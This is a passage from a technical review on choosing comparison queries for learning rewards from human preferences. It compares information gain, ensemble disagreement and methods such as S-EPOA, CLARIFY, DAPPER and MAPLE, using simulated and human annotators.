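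In all four domains, alignment rose faster with information gain than with volume removal. The researchers repeated the test without a fixed pool in every domain except Fetch, where the computation would have taken too long, and information gain again did better. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes with information gain. The table shows the average number of wrong answers per user when they had to pick one of the two options.

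| Domain | Information gain | Volume removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear system | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Driving | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Throwing | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Reaching (Fetch) | 3.5 | 5.1 |

Information gain reduced errors by 31–53%, and it helped most in the early queries, before the remaining hypotheses became hard to tell apart. Early mistakes matter because the learner uses the first answers to choose later questions.

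However, the 2019 paper also reports that information gain was only slightly better than random selection in this respect. Most of the gap in the table therefore seems to come from volume removal picking unusually hard pairs, rather than information gain picking unusually easy ones. Information gain's advantage over random selection must come mainly from avoiding questions like query C, which are easy but have predictable answers.

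The simulations also favour information gain because the learner interpreted the answers with the same formula that produced them. Its estimate of the human's uncertainty was therefore exactly right for any given weights.

### Tests with people

The same researchers then ran experiments with real participants. Fifteen people answered queries about the driving and throwing simulations, and 12 answered queries about a physical Fetch robot. Each participant saw 30 queries in random order, 15 from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced which. They had to choose one of the two trajectories every time.

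On average, participants rated the queries from information gain as easier in all three settings, with statistically significant differences (p < 0.005). Volume removal also produced several pairs per person that participants said they could not tell apart, which information gain avoided. This difference was significant for driving and throwing, but the researchers do not report a significant one for the physical robot.

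The experiment also tested whether easier questions led to better behaviour. For driving and throwing, the researchers calculated the best trajectory according to the weights learned with each rule, and asked participants which matched their preferences better. They left out the physical robot because the calculation would have been too slow. Participants significantly preferred the trajectory from information gain (p < 0.05). This is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on knowing anyone's true weights.

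One participant's comment in a separate study, which Bıyık and colleagues describe in their 2020 article, is consistent with this. The robot chose its questions by volume removal, and the participant found it tricky to work out what the questions were about.

The groups were small, and the trajectories differed in only a few features. The study also didn't include randomly chosen pairs, so it can't show whether people find questions chosen by information gain easier than random ones. This is a serious gap because the two methods performed similarly in the simulations. The study does show that people notice the weakness of volume removal and that it affects the final result. In 2024, Biyik and colleagues adopted information gain for their work on preparing queries in batches, citing the failure cases of volume removal and the consistently better results of information gain.

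### Are informative queries necessarily easy?

Bıyık and colleagues argue that a learner doesn't need a separate rule for making questions easy. If a person is likely to answer wrongly or at random, the answer carries less information, so maximising information gain already favours questions that people can answer with confidence. They stress that this is "not a heuristic addition" but part of the optimal solution. The argument relies on three assumptions:

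1. A choice is hard to the extent that the options are close in reward.
2. The learner knows how consistent the person is.
3. The features cover everything that matters to the person.

Even if all three are true, information gain does not always select the easier of two queries. Suppose that for a new query, E, the chance of choosing road 1 is 97% if the user values speed and 70% if the user values scenery. On average, users would pick the wrong road 16.5% of the time, compared with 30% for query D. But the learner selects query D, because its information gain is 0.12 bits, compared with 0.11 bits for query E. Query D has the higher gain, despite being harder, because its answer is so much less predictable.

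Bıyık and colleagues mention that a designer could give the human's uncertainty a larger weight in the formula, though they leave this to future research. In this example, raising the weight from 1 to 1.1 would be enough to put query E ahead.

#### Closeness in reward as the measure of difficulty

If one of two long videos is much better, the formula gives a value close to zero for the human's uncertainty, even if comparing them is exhausting. The formula doesn't include time or effort unless the designer adds a penalty for them.

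Like utility balance, information gain can conflict with Shubatt and Yang's findings. If the planner's model includes only users who want more speed and more scenery, the planner can predict the answer whenever one road is much better on both. The informative queries are those in which one road is much faster and the other is much more scenic, and people make the most mistakes on those.

The conflict gets worse as the planner learns. In query B, the total reward differs by 3 and the differences on the two features, weighted by their importance to the user, add up to 5, so Shubatt and Yang's ratio is 3/5, or 0.6. Suppose only two similar hypotheses remain, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 or the reverse. For the user to pick the road they prefer 95% of the time, one road must be 15 points better on speed and 15 points worse on scenery. The ratio is then 0.2, about the same as for the phone plans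 that took arithmetic to compare. Both queries have an information gain of 0.71 bits, and the formula treats them as equally easy.

How serious this problem is depends on what the learner already knows. If it has no idea whether the owner of the throwing robot likes flips, it can show two throws that differ only in the number of flips. The learner can't predict the answer, but the owner doesn't have to weigh one advantage against another. In the simulations, weights could be positive or negative, so informative questions of this kind were possible.

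Bıyık and colleagues accept that their method works only as well as its model of the person. They suggest learning a separate model for each user, or adding a term to the objective that favours pairs with one dominant difference. Their participants also rated the questions as easier, which is a fair defence of the method for short robot movements with a handful of features, where near ties were probably the main problem. It is a weaker defence for long or complicated options.

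#### A known level of consistency

Information gain depends more on the choice formula than volume removal does, because the learner calculates the human's uncertainty from that formula instead of observing it. If the formula overstates how consistent people are, their answers will be noisier than the learner predicts.

For example, suppose the learner assumes β = 1 but the user's β is 0.25. In query B, the learner predicts that the user will pick their favourite road 95% of the time, but the user does so only 68% of the time. The true information gain is 0.09 bits, not the 0.71 bits the learner calculates. After the answer, the learner also assigns 95% probability to a hypothesis when only 68% is justified, and it may take many more answers to correct a mistake.

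The weights can compensate for part of the error, since making all of them smaller has the same effect as lowering β. A learner that considers weights of different sizes can therefore infer that a person is less consistent than expected, but not that some questions confuse the person more than others.

Bıyık and colleagues address this more directly in an appendix by treating β and the threshold for "About Equal" as unknown and estimating them along with the weights. The exact calculation is much slower because it needs a new sample of weights for every possible noise level. A faster version chooses questions that are informative about the weights and the noise together, but it uses some of those questions to learn about the noise.

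They tested the faster version on 100 simulated users whose thresholds ranged from 0 to 2. Learning was slower than with a known threshold but faster than without the "About Equal" option. The test covered the threshold but not β, and each user's threshold stayed the same, so it doesn't show what would happen with people who get tired or who answer some kinds of question more reliably than others.

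#### Features that capture what matters

A question that looks easy to the planner can be a near tie for the user if the planner is missing a feature. Suppose the planner has no feature for left turns and presents query B to a user who values speed but hates turning left. If the faster road has enough left turns to offset its speed advantage, the user can't decide. The planner still predicts a confident answer, so it will treat an essentially random answer as strong evidence about speed and scenery.

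Conversely, two roads with the same speed and scenery are identical in the planner's model, so it calculates an information gain of zero and never selects them for a question. The user might still strongly prefer one because of the left turns, and their answer would have shown that the model was missing something.

Participants in the user studies were less likely to run into this problem, because ranking the features beforehand encouraged them to judge the trajectories by the features the learner already had.

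In their 2020 article, Bıyık and colleagues assume that the features are given. They suggest that learning from comparisons may cope better with poor features than learning from demonstrations alone, but say that a rigorous test was beyond the scope of the article. In one of their experiments, a robot trained only on demonstrations often failed even to reach for its target when the researchers moved an obstacle closer. A robot trained on one demonstration and 15 comparisons had much less trouble. Both robots used the same features, so the experiment gives little indication of how much better either would have done with a complete set.

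*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process. This flexible statistical model can represent, for instance, a reward that rises with speed up to a point and then falls, but it still can't account for anything the learner does not measure.

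## Selecting pairs that people can tell apart when the reward is a neural network

A weighted sum of a few features is often too simple a reward for a robot that has to open a door or learn to walk. In such cases, researchers use a neural network that computes a reward from the situation and the action at each moment. The total reward for a segment, usually a second or two of behaviour, is the sum of these rewards. Training adjusts the network until the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to these totals, gives high probabilities to the answers people gave.

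Meanwhile, the robot uses reinforcement learning to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. It tries things out and changes the policy to collect more of the network's reward. The queries usually come from the behaviour it records along the way.

Biyik and colleagues draw a representative sample of all the plausible reward weights, but this is impractical for a reward network, which can easily have 100,000 adjustable parameters. The learner therefore has no exact posterior and cannot calculate information gain exactly.

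### Disagreement between networks

The usual substitute is an ensemble, a group of networks (often three) that learn from the same answers but start from different random settings. If their predictions for a pair differ, the answers so far have not settled which segment is better. Ensemble disagreement is the variance or standard deviation of the predicted probabilities. Paul Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 when training reward networks from human comparisons, according to *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for such methods. Another common rule picks the pairs for which a single network's prediction has the highest entropy.

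The four route queries from the previous section show the difference. Suppose the planner has four networks, two of which have learned that the user values speed and two that the user values scenery.

| Query | Predictions for road 1 | Entropy of the average (bits) | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (a tie for everyone) | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| B (a large trade-off) | 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 1.00 | 0.45 |
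| C (road 1 better on both) | 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 0.29 | 0 |
| D (a small trade-off) | 70%, 70%, 30%, 30% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Entropy gives queries A and B the same score, just as volume removal does. Disagreement separates them and ranks the four queries in the same order as information gain. When the predictions are not too far apart, the two measures are closely related:

information gain ≈ variance / (2 × p(1 − p) × ln 2)

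where p is the average prediction. For query D this gives 0.12 bits, which matches the exact value. For query B it gives 0.58 bits, while the exact value is 0.71.

### Why disagreement still picks hard pairs

In the table, every network predicts a tie for query A, but real networks may not. After training on a few hundred answers, two of them might give 95% and the other two 5% for a pair that the user finds equally good. The standard deviation would be 0.45, the same as for query B. Information gain subtracts the person's expected indecision, but the only estimate of that indecision comes from the networks. If they are overconfident, a near tie looks like a question with a clear answer. Because the networks all learn from the same answers, they can also make the same mistake, and their disagreement is then too low.

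Choosing pairs by disagreement also favours near ties when the networks' errors are modest. Suppose one network overestimates segment 1's lead by 1 and another underestimates it by 1. If the true lead is 0, their predicted probabilities that segment 1 is preferred are 73% and 27%, with a standard deviation of 0.23. If the true lead is 3, they are 98% and 88%, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The Bradley–Terry curve is steepest at a lead of 0, so the same errors change the probability much more there.

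Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, derive a general version of this. They assume that each network estimates the total reward of each segment with an independent, normally distributed error of the same typical size. The variance of the predictions is then approximately

μ(1 − μ) × (1 − 1/t)

where μ is the average prediction and t depends only on the size of the errors. The first factor has the same form as the p(1 − p) that makes near ties attractive in conjoint surveys.

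The assumption of independent errors fails for almost identical segments. A network that overrates one will overrate the other by nearly the same amount, so the errors cancel when the two are compared. The result therefore mainly concerns segments that differ in the network's input but are about equally good. Some of these can still look identical to a person, because the network and the person get different information. In the tasks that Lee and colleagues chose, the network receives measurements of the robot's body and movement, while a human annotator would watch a video. A small difference in a joint angle may be invisible on screen but enough to make the networks disagree.

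Disagreement also cannot make up for robots' poor behaviour early in training. Lee and colleagues describe one remedy, PEBBLE, a widely used method that first rewards the robot for reaching unfamiliar situations before asking any questions. Mu and colleagues object that this makes the robot explore widely without producing clearly distinct behaviours.

Choosing queries by disagreement did produce many unanswerable ones in the tests in *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The simulated user skipped a pair if the two total rewards were too close. On four tasks, it could answer only 13–32% of the queries chosen by OPRL, which uses disagreement, compared with 36–50% for a baseline that does not. But OPRL led to better policies than the baseline on all nine tasks in the main comparison. For turning a dial, its success rate was 57%, compared with 14% for the baseline. The methods may differ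 in other ways, but having fewer usable answers evidently did not prevent OPRL from learning more.

Choosing uncertain pairs does not always help much. *LEMUR* (2026), which handles several objectives at once, compares random selection with a rule that picks the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed. The rule gave only a modest improvement. The amount of behaviour each query covered mattered more than which segments it contained.

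### Scoring the difference between two segments

One way to avoid hard pairs is to look for visible differences in movement. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, do this for robot arms in three steps:

1. Draw pairs of segments at random from the robot's recorded behaviour.
2. Keep the 30% with the highest motion score.
3. From these, choose the pairs whose directions of movement are least alike.

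The motion score is

1 / (summed density of segment 1 + summed density of segment 2)

The density at a position is high if the gripper spends much of the segment nearby. A gripper that hardly moves has a high summed density, so a pair scores well only if both segments contain a lot of movement. For the third step, the learner finds the main axis along which the gripper's positions vary in each segment and multiplies the two unit vectors. The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. (An axis has no built-in forward direction, so unless the software fixes one, two parallel movements could score either 1 or −1.)

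The rule does not use the reward network, so it cannot measure whether an answer would be informative. A visible difference also does not guarantee an easy choice, since two very different movements can be equally good or bad.

Ni and colleagues tested their method on six simulated tasks, such as locking a door and opening a window, with 250 to 1,000 answers per task. The version built on a learning method called MRN reached an average success rate of 97%, compared with 54% for MRN alone and 70% for the best competitor. On the door-locking task, this version came close to 100% with 250 answers, while other methods needed at least 1,000.

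However, the answers came from a program that always preferred the segment with the higher reward, so the gain cannot have come from questions being easier to answer. It must have come from more useful segments and from the other half of the method, which rewards the robot for visiting situations that it has rarely seen but that resemble those in the preference data. When the researchers removed either half, the remaining half still did better than MRN. In a separate test, they made 10% of the answers wrong, and performance fell sharply. Accuracy therefore matters, but the test does not show that people would answer these questions more accurately.

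S-EPOA measures the difference in expected reward instead. Before any questions, the robot learns a range of skills, which are behaviours distinct enough that an observer could work out from the robot's movements which skill it is using. A further network predicts the total reward of each skill according to the current reward model. The score for a pair is

(1 + gap in predicted reward) × (1 + disagreement)

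with both terms rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A pair that is middling on both scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and a pair with the highest value on one and zero on the other scores 2.

The formula can undervalue good questions. Suppose the route planner uses the average of its four networks as its current reward. In query B, the speed networks favour road 1 and the scenery networks favour road 2 by the same amount, so the predicted gap is zero. In query C, the gap is large but the disagreement is zero. If these are the extreme values among the candidates, both queries score 2, although B is the most informative and C teaches the planner nothing. Favouring large predicted gaps selects pairs where the learner expects one option to be much better, so it can miss pairs that are easy for the person but whose answer the learner cannot predict.

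Mu and colleagues tested S-EPOA on four simulated walking and running tasks, with 1,000 or 2,000 queries each, and on three robot-arm tasks with 30,000. Their simulated user answered at random when two trajectories were too close in total reward. S-EPOA did better than its competitors in most tasks. For a running two-legged figure, the simulated user could tell the trajectories apart in 46% of queries chosen by S-EPOA, compared with 24% of those chosen by disagreement. For a running four-legged robot, the share rose only from 25% with disagreement to 29% with S-EPOA.

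Part of S-EPOA's advantage probably comes from practice before the first question. The robot practises its skills for 500,000 to a million steps, compared with 9,000 for PEBBLE. S-EPOA also learned faster than its competitors when the simulated user never made mistakes, which clearer questions cannot explain. But when the researchers kept the practice and changed only the selection rule, S-EPOA's rule still did better than choosing pairs by disagreement.

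### Learning from skipped questions

A learner can also use skipped questions to estimate which pairs people will be able to answer. CLARIFY trains a network to represent each segment as a point in a space. One part of the training pushes two points apart if the person could choose between the segments, and pulls them together if the person skipped the pair. Another part takes two answered pairs and pulls the two preferred segments together, and does the same for the two rejected ones. The distance between two points then indicates how easily people can tell the segments apart.

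For each distance, the learner estimates from past queries what share of pairs people could answer. It calculates two quantities:

- the share of clear pairs minus the share of ambiguous ones, or zero if the result is negative
- the share of clear pairs divided by the share of ambiguous ones.

If 80% of pairs at some distance are clear, the two values are 0.6 and 4. If 40% are clear, they are 0 and about 0.67. The learner rescales the two values, averages them, and uses the result to set how often it keeps pairs at that distance. Among the pairs it keeps, it picks those with the highest disagreement.

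In the tests, all segments came from a fixed collection. The learner had 1,000 queries for each of seven robot-arm tasks, 500 for a running figure and 200 for a walking one. On four tasks, the simulated user could answer 47–76% of CLARIFY's queries, compared with 13–32% of OPRL's. The success rate for turning the dial was 78% with CLARIFY and 57% with OPRL, and for sweeping an object into a target area it was 68% and 61%. CLARIFY still struggled with harder tasks such as hammering a nail, where it succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 72% for a robot trained on the true reward.

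CLARIFY also seemed to need far fewer queries. With 100 queries it succeeded at turning the dial 60% of the time, about as often as its competitor with 2,000. (The paper labels this competitor as the baseline without disagreement, but its results for 1,000 queries are identical to OPRL's in the main comparison, so the label is probably wrong.)

Mu and colleagues also tried choosing only the pairs most likely to be clear. Success fell from 78% to 61% on the dial task and from 68% to 49% on the sweeping task, where OPRL had reached 61%. They suspect that the clearest pairs were too similar to one another, so successive questions were largely redundant. These results are strong evidence against choosing pairs for ease alone, even when the user skips every close pair.

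### Producing more varied behaviour

A selection rule cannot help much if all the available segments are alike. Each new policy is usually a slight modification of the last, so it behaves similarly. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a new policy from scratch after each round of ten questions and ask people to compare it with earlier policies.

They also train a network, called the discriminator, to predict whether a person can choose between two policies, using past answers of "can't decide". The robot's reward while learning a new policy is

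0.4 × predicted preference + 0.6 × predicted distinguishability from earlier policies

so it looks for behaviour that is both good and easy to compare with what the person has already seen.

The discriminator is also supposed to influence which earlier policy appears in the question, but in practice it has almost no effect on that choice. The probability of choosing a policy is proportional to e^(αD), where D is the predicted chance that the person can decide, and DAPPER sets α to 0.001. A policy with D = 1 is then only 0.1% more likely to appear than one with D = 0. In DAPPER's experiments, larger values of α made the questions clearer but less varied, and slowed learning. DAPPER's advantage therefore comes from generating different behaviour, not from selecting the clearest pairs afterwards.

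The tests used a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn a certain posture or gait. A simulated user preferred whichever policy was closer to the target, and could not choose between them when their distances from the target were too similar. This can happen even when two policies look very different. If the target body height is 45 cm, the user cannot choose between a robot that walks 8 cm too high and one that walks 8 cm too low.

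To set the cut-off, Kadokawa and colleagues had five people compare 105 pairs of videos with a reference video. When the policies were about equally far from the target, participants answered "can't decide" around 60% of the time. All of them could decide once the difference exceeded 0.4 on the researchers' scale. The researchers then ran the learning tests with cut-offs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

DAPPER needed the fewest queries at every cut-off, and the researchers estimate that it needed roughly a tenth as many as earlier methods. At a cut-off of 0.4, a standard method that compared segments from a single policy did not reach the target within 2,000 queries. DAPPER kept an advantage even when the simulated user could answer every query, so varied behaviour helps for reasons besides making pairs easier to tell apart.

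DAPPER is awkward for a person to use in one sitting, because ten answers take about 70 seconds and the person then waits 12 to 13 minutes for the next policy to train. Total time was still about half that of the fastest version of the standard method, since DAPPER needed fewer rounds.

### Do results with simulated users carry over to people?

Almost all of these results depend on simulated users, which researchers in this field call teachers. Lee and colleagues argue that testing every method on people would be too slow, but that a simulated user who never makes mistakes is unrealistic. B-Pref therefore offers six teachers, each with its own rule for answering.

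| Teacher | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Oracle | Always prefers the segment with the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | Chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the right answer, but reverses it 10% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both segments score below a threshold |
| Equal | Calls the segments equally good if their totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives each moment 10% less weight than the one after it |

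A learner can benefit from asking easier questions under only some of these rules. The Mistake teacher errs as often on obvious pairs as on near ties. The Skip teacher rejects pairs in which both segments are bad, even if one is clearly better, and answers near ties between good segments. The Stochastic and Equal teachers respond only to how close two segments are in reward, and none of the six teachers simulates difficulty in seeing a difference between segments.

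In the tests by Lee and colleagues, robots generally learned well from the Skip and Equal teachers, which were even more useful than the Oracle on a difficult four-legged walking task. Robots often learned poorly from the Stochastic and Mistake teachers. If people behave similarly, answering "can't tell" does much less damage than guessing. Researchers still use these rules. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies five modifications of the Oracle to every query at once.

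Most of the newer methods use a teacher designed around the problem the method addresses. S-EPOA's teacher guesses when the full trajectories behind two segments have similar total rewards, and S-EPOA selects pairs for which its reward model predicts different totals. A person, however, sees only the segments. If a robot runs well for a minute and then falls, a segment from the first ten seconds may be hard to compare with one from a robot that never falls, even though the full trajectories differ greatly.

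People took part in the main experiments as follows:

| Method | Queries per training run | Human answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SENIOR | 250–1,000 | None |
| S-EPOA | 1,000–30,000 | The researchers labelled small samples of pairs |
| CLARIFY | 200–1,000 | The researchers labelled samples, and gave 100 answers per run on one task |
| DAPPER | Up to 2,000 | Five people helped to set the simulated user's cut-off |

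At 7 seconds per answer, the speed of DAPPER's participants, 30,000 queries would take 58 hours.

Some evidence supports treating small differences in reward as hard to judge. In the samples for both S-EPOA and CLARIFY, the researchers' answers agreed with the true reward more often as the difference grew. But the researchers knew the tasks well and followed instructions that largely spelled out the simulator's reward. For CLARIFY's walking figure, for example, they were told to judge stability first, then speed, then posture. DAPPER's participants also had a target to compare against. These tests measure how well people can apply a given standard, which is easier to check than whether they can express their own preferences.

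CLARIFY's walking task allows a rough comparison between simulated and human answers.

| | OPRL | CLARIFY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries the simulated user could answer | 16% | 47% |
| Queries the researchers answered | 53% | 63% |
| Accuracy of the researchers' answers | 67% | 87% |
| Total reward of the robot trained on the researchers' answers | 266 | 421 |

CLARIFY tripled the share of answerable queries with the simulated user but raised it by only a fifth with the researchers, for whom the larger benefit was in accuracy. The researchers often answered close pairs incorrectly, whereas the simulated user skipped them. Multiplying the share of queries answered by the accuracy gives about 55 correct answers per 100 queries for CLARIFY and 36 for OPRL. CLARIFY did better in this test, but the test consisted of three runs per method on one task, and the people answering had designed one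 of the methods.

Simulated users can also make near ties seem less useful than they are. Under DAPPER's rule, they never give a preference for pairs below the cut-off. The five participants, however, chose in about 40% of the closest comparisons, and more than 80% of those choices were correct. A rule that avoids all such pairs would therefore lose useful answers.

The rules may also misrepresent clear preferences. Most simulated users add up the reward within a segment, but *SP3O* (2026) cites evidence that people also consider how good the final situation is. They may prefer a segment that ends with the gripper on the door handle to one that earned more reward along the way. Two segments with equal totals could therefore be easy for people to compare.

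Some researchers now replace human annotators with vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Kadokawa and colleagues gave GPT-5 three frames from each video. The model rarely chose "can't decide", so they used a statistical test on its estimates to identify undecidable pairs. With DAPPER, 24% of the pairs were undecidable, compared with 47% for the standard method. Of the answers for the remaining pairs, 85% were correct with DAPPER and 62% with the standard method.

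*SPEAR* (2026) extends this approach by combining predicted distinguishability with an information-based score, because the models it uses often don't answer when two segments lack a clear visual difference. Its first attempts also produced errors that B-Pref's rules don't cover. The model's answer depended on the order of the segments, and it often chose the later one. It also sometimes attributed details of one segment to the other.

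## Using what people say about difficulty to choose the next question

A short remark can show why a pair was hard to compare, which a skipped question can't. Mahmud and colleagues give the example of a driver who cannot rank two routes because they are very similar in safety. A planner that uses this remark can avoid asking about other pairs of equally safe routes, even on roads the driver has never seen.

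The MAPLE system gives a user's remarks about difficulty to a large language model to predict whether the user could answer the next candidate question. It also uses the model to make a first guess at what the user wants.

### From instructions to reward weights

MAPLE calls its features concepts because each has a name in ordinary language, such as "safety" or "scenic". The user starts by describing what they want. MAPLE gives the language model this description, the list of concepts and some examples of instructions paired with weights, and asks for a weight for each concept. It repeats the request with some randomness in the model's output, which produces several sets of weights. A formula then assigns a probability to every possible set:

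P(weights | instructions) ∝ e^(−b × average distance from the language model's sets)

The constant b controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. Suppose the user mentions being in a hurry, and the model suggests weights of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for speed. If b = 5 and only the speed weight matters, a weight of 0.8 starts out about 14 times as likely as a weight of 0.2.

Mahmud and colleagues also tried asking the model for a minimum and maximum for each weight, treating every value inside the range as equally likely and every value outside it as impossible. This is risky because no number of answers can raise a probability that starts at zero. The first method did better in both of their benchmarks, and they report results only for that one.

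After each question, the user can give a choice, an explanation for it, and a remark about how hard the question was. The choice changes the weights through the Bradley–Terry model, and the explanation changes them through the language model. The remark about difficulty only affects which questions come next. This wastes some information, since a driver who can't choose between two routes because they are equally safe has also revealed that safety matters a lot to them.

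### How the filter works

MAPLE selects each question in four steps:

1. Score every pair in the pool with an acquisition function and sort the pairs from highest to lowest.
2. Keep the top K pairs. In the experiments, K was 10.
3. Starting with the highest-ranked pair, show the language model the pair and the user's earlier remarks about difficulty, and ask whether the user could answer.
4. Ask the user about the first pair the model accepts. If the model rejects all K, ask about the top-ranked pair anyway.

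(Mahmud and colleagues describe the result as the least difficult of the K pairs, but their algorithm never compares difficulty. It stops at the first pair the model accepts.)

How much the filter helps depends on three rates:

- a, the share of candidate pairs that the user can answer
- Y1, the share of answerable pairs that the model accepts
- Y0, the share of unanswerable pairs that the model rejects.

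In the route-planning benchmark, the simulated user could answer about 64% of randomly chosen pairs. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro had a Y1 of 0.72 and a Y0 of 0.62. Out of 100 random pairs, 64 are answerable and the model accepts 46 of them. The other 36 are unanswerable, and the model accepts 14. It therefore accepts 60 pairs, of which 46, or 77%, are answerable. This is Bayes' rule:

P(answerable | accepted) = aY1 / (aY1 + (1 − a)(1 − Y0))

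The same rule is simpler in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a pair is answerable by Y1 / (1 − Y0), so the filter helps only if Y0 + Y1 is greater than 1. The sum is exactly 1 for a model that accepts everything (Y0 = 0, Y1 = 1) and for one that tosses a coin (Y0 = Y1 = 0.5), so neither improves on having no filter.

The formula assumes that the model keeps going until it accepts a pair. With a limit of K candidates and the fallback in step 4, the chance of an answerable question is

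(1 − r^(K−1)) × P(answerable | accepted) + r^(K−1) × a

where r is the chance that the model rejects a candidate, which is 0.40 here. With K = 1 the filter has no effect, because the user gets the top-ranked pair whatever the model decides. With K = 2 the result is 72%, with K = 3 it is 75%, and by K = 10 it has reached 77%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from being able to reject one or two pairs.

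### Which language models can judge difficulty

Mahmud and colleagues tested five language models on 500 queries. HomeGrid, the second benchmark, simulates a household robot.

| Language model | Routing: Y0 | Routing: Y1 | Sum | HomeGrid: Y0 | HomeGrid: Y1 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.48 | 1.04 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 1.11 |
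| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.43 | 1.27 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 1.11 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.28 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.72 | 1.34 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.37 |

Mistral 7B, a small model that runs on a desktop computer, has a sum below 1 on both benchmarks, so using it as a filter would be slightly worse than using no filter. Gemini 1.5 Pro has the highest sums, and the researchers used it for their main tests of the filter. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may be much better at this.

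The sum shows whether a filter helps, but not which filter is best. GPT-4o has a lower sum than Gemini for routing, but it rejects far more of the unanswerable pairs. Acceptance by GPT-4o multiplies the odds that a pair is answerable by 2.7, compared with 1.9 for Gemini. If 64% of all pairs were answerable, 82% of the pairs GPT-4o accepted would be answerable.

The drawback is that GPT-4o also rejects more than half of the answerable pairs, including many of the highest-ranked ones. Mahmud and colleagues derive a second formula for the chance that the user gets the highest-ranked answerable pair. The model has to reject every unanswerable pair above it and then accept it. For a long list of candidates, the chance is

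aY1 / (1 − (1 − a)Y0)

When users can answer 64% of pairs, the chance of asking the best answerable pair is 59% with Gemini as the filter and 39% with GPT-4o. Without a filter, the chance is 64%, because the top-ranked pair is the best answerable one whenever the user can answer it. Filtering with either model does some harm by this measure. The loss may be small in practice, because the second- or third-ranked pair is often nearly as informative as the first.

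### Why the filter fell short of its prediction

The formula predicts that 77% of the routing questions would be answerable with Gemini as the filter, but the observed rate was 58%. The prediction assumes that the pairs reaching the filter are as easy as random ones, but these pairs come from the top of the ranking. When Mahmud and colleagues asked the top-ranked question each time without a filter, the user could answer only 43% of the questions.

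With a = 0.43, the formula gives 59%, almost exactly the observed figure. So the language model performed about as well as expected, but the pairs it received from the ranking were hard. Even after filtering, the questions were answerable less often than randomly chosen pairs.

The ranking score explains why the pairs were hard. Mahmud and colleagues use the variation ratio, which is 1 minus the probability of the most likely answer. A learner would normally average its predictions over all the possible weights first, and then subtract the larger one from 1. The result measures the learner's uncertainty. The formula they print does this in the opposite order:

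score = average over weights of [1 − the larger of P(A | weights) and P(B | weights)]

For any weights, the expression in brackets is the chance that the user picks the option they like less. Its average therefore measures the user's uncertainty, the quantity that information gain subtracts. Ranking questions from highest score to lowest would put the ones users are most likely to get wrong at the top.

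The scores for the four route queries used earlier show the effect:

| Query | Printed score | Usual variation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (a tie for everyone) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B (a large trade-off) | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| C (road 1 better on both) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| D (a small trade-off) | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The printed score ranks query A first, even though A is useless. It also ties query B, the most informative of the four, with query C, whose answer the planner already has.

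The preprint by Mahmud and colleagues contains the same formula as the published article. The formula may still be a notation error, and the software may average in the usual order. The observed drop from 64% to 43% doesn't show whether this is the case, because the usual variation ratio also gives ties the highest possible score. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the variation ratio tends to select more challenging queries.

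The simulated user cannot answer when the two routes are too close on the two concepts that matter most to that user, so the drop is also not a direct count of near ties. If one route is much safer and the other much more scenic, the pair counts as answerable even when these advantages cancel out and the Bradley–Terry model gives each route an even chance of being chosen.

MAPLE can work with any acquisition function. Information gain gives query A a score of zero, so it should send fewer ties to the filter. But Mahmud and colleagues tested only the variation ratio, and part of their filter's benefit came from correcting errors in that ranking. How much the filter would improve a better ranking is unknown.

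The formula also treats the candidates as independent, although the top ten pairs are often similar. In HomeGrid, the 60 trajectories form 1,770 pairs, and the filter checks only the top ten, about 0.6% of them. If all ten are difficult for the same reason, a language model that recognises the difficulty will reject them all, and the user will get the top-ranked pair anyway.

### Results in the two benchmarks

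The routing benchmark uses street data from OpenStreetMap and ten concepts, including time, safety, scenery and nearby charging stations. Mahmud and colleagues built the pool of routes from 200 random pairs of starting points and destinations, along with random weights. They also prepared two sets of 50 simulated users, one with instructions that describe the weights plainly and one with instructions that resemble everyday conversation, such as a description of a relaxed weekend drive with the family.

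HomeGrid is a small grid world in which a robot moves around a home. Its concepts include avoiding walls and furniture, and not putting plates on the floor or objects on the stove.

The researchers first tested the effect of language alone, with randomly chosen questions and no filter. They compared MAPLE with B-REX, a Bayesian method that learns only from comparisons. The table shows the results after five answers, with instructions in everyday language. Accuracy is the share of new pairs for which the system correctly predicts the user's preference. Extra cost is how much worse the resulting behaviour is than behaviour planned with the user's true weights, when both are judged by those weights.

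| Method | Routing accuracy | Routing extra cost | HomeGrid accuracy | HomeGrid extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B-REX | 79% | 0.66 | 82% | 1.40 |
| MAPLE with Mistral 7B | 85% | 0.34 | 92% | 0.67 |
| MAPLE with GPT-4o | 88% | 0.22 | 87% | 0.89 |
| MAPLE with GPT-4o mini | 87% | 0.29 | 83% | 3.90 |
| MAPLE with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 0.26 | 87% | 1.00 |
| MAPLE with Mistral Large 2 | 85% | 0.27 | 85% | 0.55 |

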